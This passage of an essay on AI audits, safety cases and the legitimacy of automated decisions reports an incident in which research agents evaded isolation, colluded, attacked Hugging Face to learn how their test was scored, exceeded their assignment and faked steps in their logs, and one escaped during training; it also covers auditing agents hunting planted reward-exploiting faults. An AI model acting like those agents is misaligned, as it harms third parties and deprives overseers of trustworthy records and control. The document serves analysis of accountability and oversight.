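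Suppose it does this and estimates that a slightly lower cut-off would admit 300 more people who would repay and 40 who would not. The lender cannot decide from this estimate alone whether to lower the cut-off. It would lose money on the 40 defaults, while refusals harm the 300 people who would have repaid, so a lender that considers only its own losses will ignore that harm. Its board has the authority to decide how much of the lender's money to risk, but much less claim to decide what risk of wrongful refusal applicants should accept. This is one reason legislatures restrict the grounds on which lenders may refuse people.

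The choice of risk also affects who is to blame later. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) argues that people who delegate to a system can be to blame for a harm they did not foresee, even if they were not negligent, when the decision to use the system did not serve a purpose that justified imposing the risk. In one of her examples, a care home's lifting robot injures a resident after an unusual request coincides with noise from a lawnmower. On her account, the manager cannot defend himself with the robot's test results alone. He and the people who designed and approved the robot must also explain why using it to lift residents was worth the risk to residents. Porter's standard is strict, but it correctly identifies what a person agrees to defend by signing a safety case.

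### Producing evidence and vouching for it

An analyst who reports that employees found 170 of 200 planted errors vouches for the count. Whoever signs the safety case also vouches that the test was a good one and that the result is good enough to put the system into use. The analyst can report the count accurately and still disagree with the decision to sign.

People who rely on an assurer need her to be competent to find faults, independent of whoever wants a favourable opinion, and exposed to some loss if she is wrong. An assurer can have some of these qualities without the others. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was competent and had much to lose when it audited the energy company Enron. But in 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for other work, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. The threat of ruin was apparently too remote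 to outweigh those fees. Enron's accounts turned out to be misleading, and Andersen collapsed in 2002.

The United States Congress responded by making managers sign as well. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify a false one. An equivalent rule for AI would require a named executive, as well as the outside assessor, to certify the safety case.

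### When audits become rituals

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often produce comfort instead of knowledge. Over the previous two decades, Britain had extended audits from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors usually cannot observe the work, so they check the organisation's own systems for controlling it. The organisation then puts its effort into records that auditors can check. A hospital with excellent paperwork can pass despite poor care, and when a scandal follows, people tend to demand more audits.

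Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not read the reports it was supposed to check. Haddon-Cave concluded that the work had suffered from a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway after decades of flying.

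Researchers on AI auditing have responded to this kind of criticism by designing audits that are harder to reduce to paperwork. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Deborah Raji and colleagues, proposed that companies audit their own systems throughout development. Internal auditors can read design documents, question engineers and test a prototype before it hurts anyone, while outsiders usually see only the finished product. But internal auditors work for the company and may share its assumptions.

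External audits can have a measurable effect without such access. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that guessed people's gender from photographs. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products the following year and added two more companies.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
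| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The audit is the most likely explanation for the improvement, though five companies are too few to prove it. The auditors tested the products directly, published the companies' names and came back to check. Power's criticism applies much more strongly to audits that examine only an organisation's procedures. Lending is harder to audit from outside than face recognition, because auditors can photograph faces themselves but need repayment records that only the lender has. In 2022 Raji and other co-authors therefore called for outside auditors to have legal rights of access and for a body to accredit them.

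### What an AI auditor can find

AI systems can already produce a lot of the evidence. In 2025 Anthropic tested three kinds of auditing agent on models in which its researchers had planted hidden faults. The first agent investigated a model that had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored it. The agent identified this root cause in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. In an earlier exercise with a similar model, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. The second agent wrote tests for a suspected fault, and 88% of the tests distinguished the faulty model from a normal one. The third looked for anything unusual and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

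Newer models probably do better, but the three results show that these agents were good at testing for a fault that somebody had already described and much worse at working out what was wrong. They also had less information about their own performance than a signer would need. The researchers could measure the 42% success rate only because they had planted the fault and could check the answers. When an auditing agent finds no fault in a real system, nobody knows whether it missed one.

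The auditor may also make the same mistakes as the system it audits. Suppose the lender's system decides 20,000 applications a year and gets 5% of them wrong, and a reviewer checks every decision.

| Reviewer | Errors missed | Uncaught errors, as a share of all cases | Applicants affected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% | 1,000 |
| One with different blind spots | 10% | 0.5% | 100 |
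| One that shares the system's blind spots | 60% | 3% | 600 |
| Two whose misses are unrelated | 1% | 0.05% | 10 |

The last row depends on the two reviewers failing on different cases. If the lender runs the reviewer with shared blind spots twice, the second run will mostly miss what the first one missed, and nearly 600 applicants will still be affected.

The lender could easily mistake the third row for the second. If it tests the reviewer on planted errors, the reviewer may catch 90% of them and still miss most of the errors the lending system makes. A better check is to have people reread a random sample of the decisions the reviewer passed. In a sample of 500, they would expect to find about 15 errors if the reviewer shared the system's blind spots and two or three if it did not.

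*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, gives evidence that AI models share blind spots. It compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the AI reviewer from a different company therefore helps less than one would hope.

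Companies also use their own models to evaluate themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made these ratings. The method is understandable, because a person could not have read and rated so much work in reasonable time. But if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the ratings might be too high. Outsiders could check by rating a sample of the work themselves.

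An AI auditor can be competent at some tasks, and its independence depends on how it was built and who runs it. But it has nothing to lose if its opinion is wrong. An auditing firm can still sell an opinion based largely on AI work, as long as the firm signs it, knows how often its tools fail and pays damages if it was careless.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face led to an unusually detailed public account of a failure at an AI company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, traced the intrusion to its agents the next day, told Hugging Face, and made its involvement public on 21 July.

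OpenAI investigated itself and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also let in three outside researchers. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers read records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

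Their access was limited. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the activity, so they could not question it, and they had to request data from OpenAI's infrastructure instead of searching for it themselves. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave them about 285 records it had selected. When they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied records covering the vast majority of the agents involved. This real debate between an actor and its questioners produced a better account.

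OpenAI set the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had investigated or whether its planned remedies would help. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the researchers' private report had more than 100. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

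METR took no payment, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. The more serious threat to their independence was the need to be invited again. Wijk and colleagues say they did not want to discourage companies from admitting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* at LessWrong, an online forum, blamed OpenAI for the terms. The commenter wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

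According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR wants a fuller inquiry that would also establish whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower investigations that give the public basic facts sooner.

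### What the two reports established

The joint report and OpenAI's own technical report came out on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. Some took part even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment.

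OpenAI's report covered the human side, which the outside researchers had agreed not to assess. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation, but those on call advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and made repairs. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the events that led to the intrusion began the next day. The leaders who handled the outage had not understood what the agents' messages meant.

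OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

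A forum would want to know who made the decision on 27 June, what they knew and who approved the restart. No independent investigator had the job of answering these questions. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore got independent evidence about the agents but only OpenAI's account of its own staff. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrassed it, but an actor that chooses the questions can be candid and still leave out those it least wants to answer.

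### One of the suspects as an assistant

The outside researchers had six days to analyze more than a thousand very long records. They could not read them all in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case,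 it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other attacking agents had approved the change.

A human investigator would be unlikely to excuse a burglar because other burglars had approved. The example shows how a second AI review can make an error worse when both reviewers share the same outlook. The researchers found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but say they might have missed one. They also think they could not have done the investigation in the time available without the model, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller inquiry.

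The records also needed checking, because many of the attacking agents had looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the records contained faked steps, though the fakes the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot. An auditor who relies on an agent's logs still has to establish that the agent could not alter them.

### Who bore the consequences

OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed some of its training runs. Deactivating a model is a form of control, not a sanction, and OpenAI imposed the delays on itself. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue" because the phrase suggests that the remedy is a better-behaved model and distracts from the people who gave the model the means to do harm.

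Hugging Face, which suffered the intrusion, could not force a quick answer. It asked OpenAI for the complete records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither.

Members of a United States Senate subcommittee then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as "releasing" the experimental model, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. On 30 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the plaintiffs had argued that "OpenAI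 is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the suit meritless.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he objects to (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published.

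The complaint also bears on whether OpenAI's public account was complete. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes an allegation that the company had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court had tested the claim.

California is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two entities would together owe $400,000, about as much as METR's free use of OpenAI's models was worth. A court could count the violations differently, but orders to change conduct or surrender profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

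### Rules that require an outside opinion

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its law, SB 315, covers companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

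The law addresses several of the weaknesses in the Hugging Face investigation. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and give the full report to the state's attorney general on request.

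But the developer still chooses and presumably pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing. The audit also concerns compliance. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), it covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, how good its internal controls are, where it has materially deviated and what it should improve. A developer with a weak safety plan might pass by following it faithfully, which is almost exactly Power's criticism. The law also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors of advanced AI have only begun to agree on theirs, while accountants have had decades to do so.

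The auditor gives the opinion, but only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that. An injured company such as Hugging Face could not sue under the law. Developers must separately report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so poor monitoring delays the report.

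California's law on advanced AI has no such audit requirement, but the state's legislators have considered other ways to organise assurance. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. The defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it could also have left victims worse off when the certifier was wrong. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct, so that auditors also had something to lose.

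Other commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Embedded evaluators would not need an invitation after each incident, but the company could still decide whom to admit and what they may publish.

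OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training, which would address a gap exposed by the July incident. The model behind most of the intrusion was never meant for release, so a safety case written just before release would not have covered it. A safety case for training would also need someone with the authority to stop a run. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training. OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape within minutes, but according to the complaint the run continued for two more hours until people intervened.

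The United Kingdom has concentrated on building a profession of AI assurers. The government's roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, sets out plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards certifying or registering individual assurers, and for an £11 million fund for new methods. The roadmap does not require developers to hire an assurer. A certified assurer could lose her certificate for signing a careless opinion, which gives her the kind of stake that an AI auditor lacks.

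## Correct decisions and legitimate decisions

A certified assurer can establish how often a system makes mistakes, but not whether the organisation using it has the right to decide other people's cases. Political philosophers call that right *legitimacy*. A decision need not be correct to be legitimate, and correctness alone does not make it legitimate.

### Four questions about one refusal

Suppose a government agency refuses a man a disability benefit. People can ask four different questions about the refusal:

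- *Correctness*: does he really fail to meet the criteria?
- *Legality*: did someone with the legal power to refuse him follow the required procedure?
- *Legitimacy*: did the agency have the right to make a decision that binds him?
- *Perceived legitimacy*: do he and others believe that it had this right?

A neighbour who knows the rules might correctly conclude that a claimant doesn't qualify, but her conclusion binds nobody. If a properly appointed official refused him because she misread his medical report, her refusal would still stand until someone overturned it. A decision can also be legal without being legitimate. A statute authorised officials in apartheid South Africa to classify people by race, but the state had no right to impose it on people it would not allow to vote.

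The sociologist Max Weber thought people believe a ruler is rightful because of tradition, the ruler's charisma, or the fact that the ruler governs under legal rules. David Beetham objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that if belief is all that matters, a ruler can become legitimate through good propaganda. In his view, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, beliefs shared by the rulers and the ruled can justify those rules, and people show their consent through acts such as voting. An outsider can check each of these conditions. For example, a popular benefits system would fail the first if the agency running it secretly broke its own rules.

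### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to rule. He asks those who think it does, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour drinks too much, which gives him a reason to listen to her but does not allow her to pour away his wine.

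Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. Tossing a coin between two policies would be fair, but hardly anyone would want a government to work that way. He argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. He adds that power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Rule by experts fails this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

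This argument is weaker against a system with a narrow task. If the legislature has set clear criteria for a benefit, and auditors have tested the system on thousands of well-documented cases, reasonable people have little reason to disagree about whether it applies the criteria better than officials do. They have much more reason to disagree about the criteria themselves, such as how much pain makes someone unable to work. Estlund's objection is therefore stronger against a system that sets rules than against one that applies them, although applying a vague rule often involves deciding what it means.

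Seth Lazar, a philosopher who writes about the power of computer systems, distinguishes the questions of what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. Accurate results help to answer only the first. He also argues that people who exercise power through such systems have a duty to explain it, because reasonably competent members of the community must be able to work out for themselves that the power is legitimate. They cannot do this if nobody explains how the system makes decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) concludes from this that explanations are a requirement of legitimacy, not just a convenience for users.

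The agency owes the duty Lazar describes to the whole community, so it differs from the duty to tell the man why he lost his benefit. The public needs to know who chose the criteria, what evidence the agency has that the system follows them, and who can change them. It may not need an account of every calculation. An agency could meet either duty without meeting the other.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, tries to separate authority from accuracy by imagining AI that carries out every specified task perfectly. Yao says somebody would still have to choose its purposes, answer for the results and give people a way to challenge them. In one example, an agency sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody she can reach can explain why the rule was written as it was. Yao stipulates that the perfect system has no authority over purposes, so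 the thought experiment proves less than it seems to. It does show that removing every error would still leave the applicant without an explanation of the rule.

### Why a better judge might deserve obedience

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is much more favorable to accurate systems. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authorities exist to serve the people under them. On this *service conception*, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by judging for yourself. For example, a patient who takes ten medicines wants to avoid dangerous combinations. If she does this better by obeying her pharmacist than by studying the leaflets, the pharmacist's instructions can have authority for her. This test does not require the pharmacist to be elected or, on its face,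 to be human.

Raz also thought that a legitimate directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, not just count as one more reason. A calculation shows why. Suppose a caseworker is right about 90% of benefit claims and a system is right about 97%. If she overrides the system whenever she disagrees with it, her verdict always stands and her error rate stays at 10%. If the two never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 13,000 of 100,000 claims, and the system would be right on 10,000 of those. She should override it only if she can recognise the other 3,000, where she is right and the system is wrong.

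This is a serious argument for letting accurate systems decide. Anyone who rejects it has to explain to the people the caseworker wrongly refuses why it was more important for her to decide than for them to get their money.

Raz set limits on the argument, however, and several of them matter here:

- Some mistakes are clear without any re-examination of the reasons. If someone adds up a column of whole numbers and gets a fraction, you can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. A caseworker can likewise reject a decision that lists a living claimant as dead.
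- In some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. An accurate matchmaking system would have no authority over whom people marry.
- People must be able to know that the authority meets the test. If an agency keeps its error rates secret, nobody outside it has a reason to defer.
- Authority depends on the person and the subject. A system that is right about 97% of all claimants may be wrong about most people with a rare illness, and those people have no reason to defer to its average.
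- A directive must be, or at least be presented as, somebody's view of what its subjects should do. It is doubtful that a score is anybody's view, though an agency can adopt the score as its own. The agency would then be the authority, and the system its instrument.

The theory is also hard to apply to a refused benefit. The pharmacist's instructions help the patient do what she already has reason to do, whereas a refusal tells the agency not to pay the man and does not help him do anything. The service conception therefore gives the agency's staff a good reason to follow the system, but it gives the man much less reason to accept their decision. Raz's defenders could reply that the man, like everyone else, has reason to support a fair distribution of public money. He does, but he may also have reason to want a say in what counts as fair.

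The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects more generally that an expert's better judgment gives people a reason to defer to her, but her right to demand deference has to come from something else. Suppose you would save more for retirement by treating a financial expert's advice as an order. If you ignore her, you are being foolish, but you have not disobeyed anyone entitled to your obedience.

### AI judges and the quality of their opinions

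The law professor Eugene Volokh applies a similar argument to courts. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a contest in which evaluators compare an AI system's opinions with those of human judges, without knowing which is which. He would assess the system by its opinions rather than by how it produces them, and he thinks we should be willing to let it decide cases if it does at least as well as the average judge.

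People already largely treat human judges this way. Litigants and higher courts assess the written opinion, since they cannot observe the judge's thinking. If critics say a machine lacks compassion, Volokh can reply that evaluators should check whether its opinions show the compassion that good judging requires. An AI judge could also make courts affordable for people who now give up valid claims because of the cost.

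The evaluators in his contest would need the full record of the case, since an opinion can be persuasive because it leaves out an awkward fact. They would also need to test whether the system decides similar cases consistently, because the reasons a language model gives in one case do not bind it in later ones.

Estlund's question applies here too, because a professor who writes better opinions than the local judge still cannot decide the judge's cases. Volokh can accept this, since he is asking whom lawmakers should appoint, and the appointment would confer the authority to decide. The parties to a private dispute can grant that authority themselves by consenting. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that depend on documents, if both sides agree. A human arbitrator reviews the result.

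Volokh's test is a good way to decide whether a system is competent enough to be a judge, but public courts would need more than a successful contest. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that administrative law still ties its standards for delegation, reason-giving and review to human officials. Legislators who appointed an AI judge would have to decide what replaces a judge's oath, her duty to withdraw from cases in which she has an interest, and the procedure for removing her.

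### What 7,000 fewer errors would justify

Suppose a country has to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year. A tribunal gets 10% of them wrong but gives reasons and allows appeals, while an AI system gets 3% wrong and does neither. The AI system makes 7,000 fewer errors, and many of the 7,000 people affected would use the money to pay their rent.

The tribunal's appeals reduce this advantage. Suppose that in both cases 80% of the errors are wrongful refusals, half of those refusals are appealed, and three-quarters of those appeals succeed. Nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

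| | Tribunal with appeal | System without appeal | System with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrongful refusals among them | 8,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Refusals corrected on appeal | 3,000 | 0 | 900 |
| Errors that remain | 7,000 | 3,000 | 2,100 |

Even after appeals, the tribunal leaves 4,000 more errors a year than the system without appeal. Anyone who prefers the tribunal on these figures must think that reasons and a right of appeal justify this large number of extra errors. A claimant who did not yet know how her own case would go might well choose the system's 3% risk of error over the tribunal's 7%.

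But the agency cannot make the change on its own authority, even with these figures. If the law entitles claimants to reasons and an appeal, the agency cannot take those rights away to gain accuracy, however large the gain. It can present the figures to the legislature as an argument for changing the law.

The legislature would also have to consider who suffers the remaining errors. A tribunal with many members probably makes mistakes of many kinds, whereas the system's 3,000 errors could fall mostly on people with the same few illnesses, and it might refuse the same people every year. Without reasons or appeals, these people would be unlikely to discover what they had in common. The agency would also lose evidence, because successful appeals can reveal that an error rate has risen.

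The accurate system with an appeal, in the last column, removes most of the dilemma because it leaves the fewest errors and gives each claimant someone to question. Someone who cares about results and someone who cares about procedure could both choose it. In practice, the obstacle is usually the cost of a proper appeal.

An appeal would also have to remain meaningful over time. Yao warns of "capacity dissolution", in which an institution keeps producing good decisions while its people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. If the system handled every first decision for ten years, few remaining officials might have ever assessed a disability claim, and reviewers might handle appeals by just running the system again. The agency could guard against this by having people decide a random sample of claims from the beginning.

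An appeal can establish whether the system applied the criteria correctly to one claimant, but public authorisation lets the legislature decide whether those criteria are right, how many wrongful refusals it will accept to prevent one wrongful payment, and when to withdraw the system. If the legislature does this openly and the appeal works, letting the system make the first decision seems legitimate. Some people would still insist on a human decision as a matter of respect. That argument seems more persuasive for a prison sentence, which condemns someone on behalf of the community, than for a calculation of income.

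### Abiri's three principles

Abiri, a legal scholar, turns these ideas into advice for regulators. He uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, a widespread belief among those subject to power that it is exercised rightfully. His main example is social media. Platforms made it much easier to publish and organise, but people still questioned why a few companies should set the rules for public speech.

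Abiri's principle of *integration* is that consequential rules for AI should come from institutions people already accept as rule-makers. For the benefits system, the rules would be set by statute or public rule-making, not in a supplier's settings file. For private companies with great public influence, he suggests options such as industry codes supervised by a regulator.

*Familiarity* means that people should be able to find the rules, understand them and predict roughly how the system will treat them. The agency could publish a short rulebook listing the factors that matter, keep its terms stable and announce important changes in advance. Where a full technical explanation of an output is not feasible, Abiri would accept published principles, plain-language letters for serious decisions and a reliable way to get a decision reconsidered.

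*Contestation* means that the refused man can get a credible review of the decision. He must be able to file a challenge easily and get an answer by a published deadline. An impartial reviewer must have access to the information needed to judge the case, including how the system works. The review must be able to change his result and, if the same fault keeps appearing, the rule.

Abiri says that none of these principles replaces the others. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, publishes reasoned opinions and may make those decisions fairer, but it doesn't explain why Meta should have so much power over public discussion. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes policies and holds consultations that change nothing.

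That warning matters because Abiri defines legitimacy by what people believe. A clever but empty consultation might convince people, and the system would then be legitimate on a strict reading of his definition. He cites Beetham for the definition, but Beetham wanted to avoid this result. The principles are better than the definition, since Lazar and Estlund would have their own reasons to support public rule-making, understandable rules and real appeals, even if people were content without them.

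### Rights to reasons in European law

European Union law already gives people some of what Abiri recommends. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, organisations may make purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the decision rests on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Another article entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

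In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what these rights cover. It ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision merely by calculating a score, if a lender relies heavily on that score. Otherwise the lender could have said that its staff made the decision, and the agency that it only supplied a number.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit assessment company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome could be. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to give the disputed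 material to a court or regulator, which would weigh the interests on both sides and decide what she could see.

The woman with the medical bankruptcy could use this right to learn how the system reached her score, but not to make the lender justify treating illness like overspending. If she contests the decision, a human reviewer may consider her objection that the two are different, but the GDPR does not say what standard the reviewer must apply.

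Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a broader right. It covers decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems, including those for credit, public benefits and education, even if a human makes the final decision. The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so people probably cannot make much use of it before 2 December 2027.

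### The exam grades of 2020

England's exam grading in 2020 is a good test of how much people care about accuracy. The government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and teachers instead submitted the grade they expected each pupil to get and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, feared that teachers would be too generous, so it used a statistical model to estimate each school's spread of grades, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years and its pupils' earlier attainment. The model then assigned those grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

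A-level grades, which decide university places, were published on 13 August 2020, and about 39% were lower than teachers had proposed. After protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the grading model on 17 August. Pupils received their teachers' grade, or the model's if it was higher.

Part of the objection was about error. When Ofqual tested the model on the previous year's results, it reproduced very roughly 60% of A-level grades exactly, with large differences between subjects. Ordinary marking is also inexact. Ofqual estimated in 2018 that a pupil had about a 96% chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given in mathematics, but little more than 50% in one English subject. The model also relied on teachers' grades for very small classes, which are more common in private schools, so pupils in those classes benefited more from their teachers' generosity.

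The teachers' grades were probably no more accurate overall than the model's. About 25% of A-level entries received one of the top two grades in 2019, compared with about 28% under the model and about 38% under the teachers' grades. If people had objected only to inaccuracy, they should have objected to the teachers' grades too. But this doesn't settle whether they had other objections, because hardly anyone protests against a grade that is too high. The public reaction would have been more informative if Ofqual had replaced the model with equally strict teachers' grades.

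Lack of formal authority does not explain the reaction either. Ofqual is a statutory regulator. The education secretary had directed it to keep grades in line with earlier years, and it had consulted the public in April and received more than 12,000 responses. In Abiri's terms, it did fairly well on integration but worse on familiarity, since it published its 319-page technical report on the day pupils got their results.

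Much of the anger was about what the model based its grades on. A strong pupil at a school with weak results could lose a university place because of how earlier pupils had performed. This objection would remain even if her predicted grade were right, because she had no chance to show what she could do. She also had no effective way to challenge the result. Schools could appeal errors in the data or procedure, but a pupil could not appeal because the grade underrated her. A late promise to let pupils rely on their practice exams collapsed within days. Ofqual also took the view that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply, because teachers had supplied the rankings.

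The protesters therefore objected to errors in some cases, but also to Ofqual's claim to have the authority to give an individual a grade on these grounds without a proper appeal. Few people denied that Ofqual could regulate grades. Better predictions would have helped some pupils, but would not have answered the objection about authority.

### Albania's virtual minister

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, defended his AI "minister" Diella mainly by pointing to the results it would produce. He wanted public tenders to be completely free of corruption. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website. Rama introduced it as a minister in September 2025, and bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that it would oversee all public procurement. The BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption,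 says Albania's PM* called the appointment symbolic, because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18.

Even if Diella always picked the best bid, as promised, a losing company could still ask why it had lost, and taxpayers could ask who had decided to buy a road instead of a clinic. An evaluator that nobody can bribe would be a great improvement in a country with persistent procurement fraud, but it would not settle who has the right to choose what the country buys.

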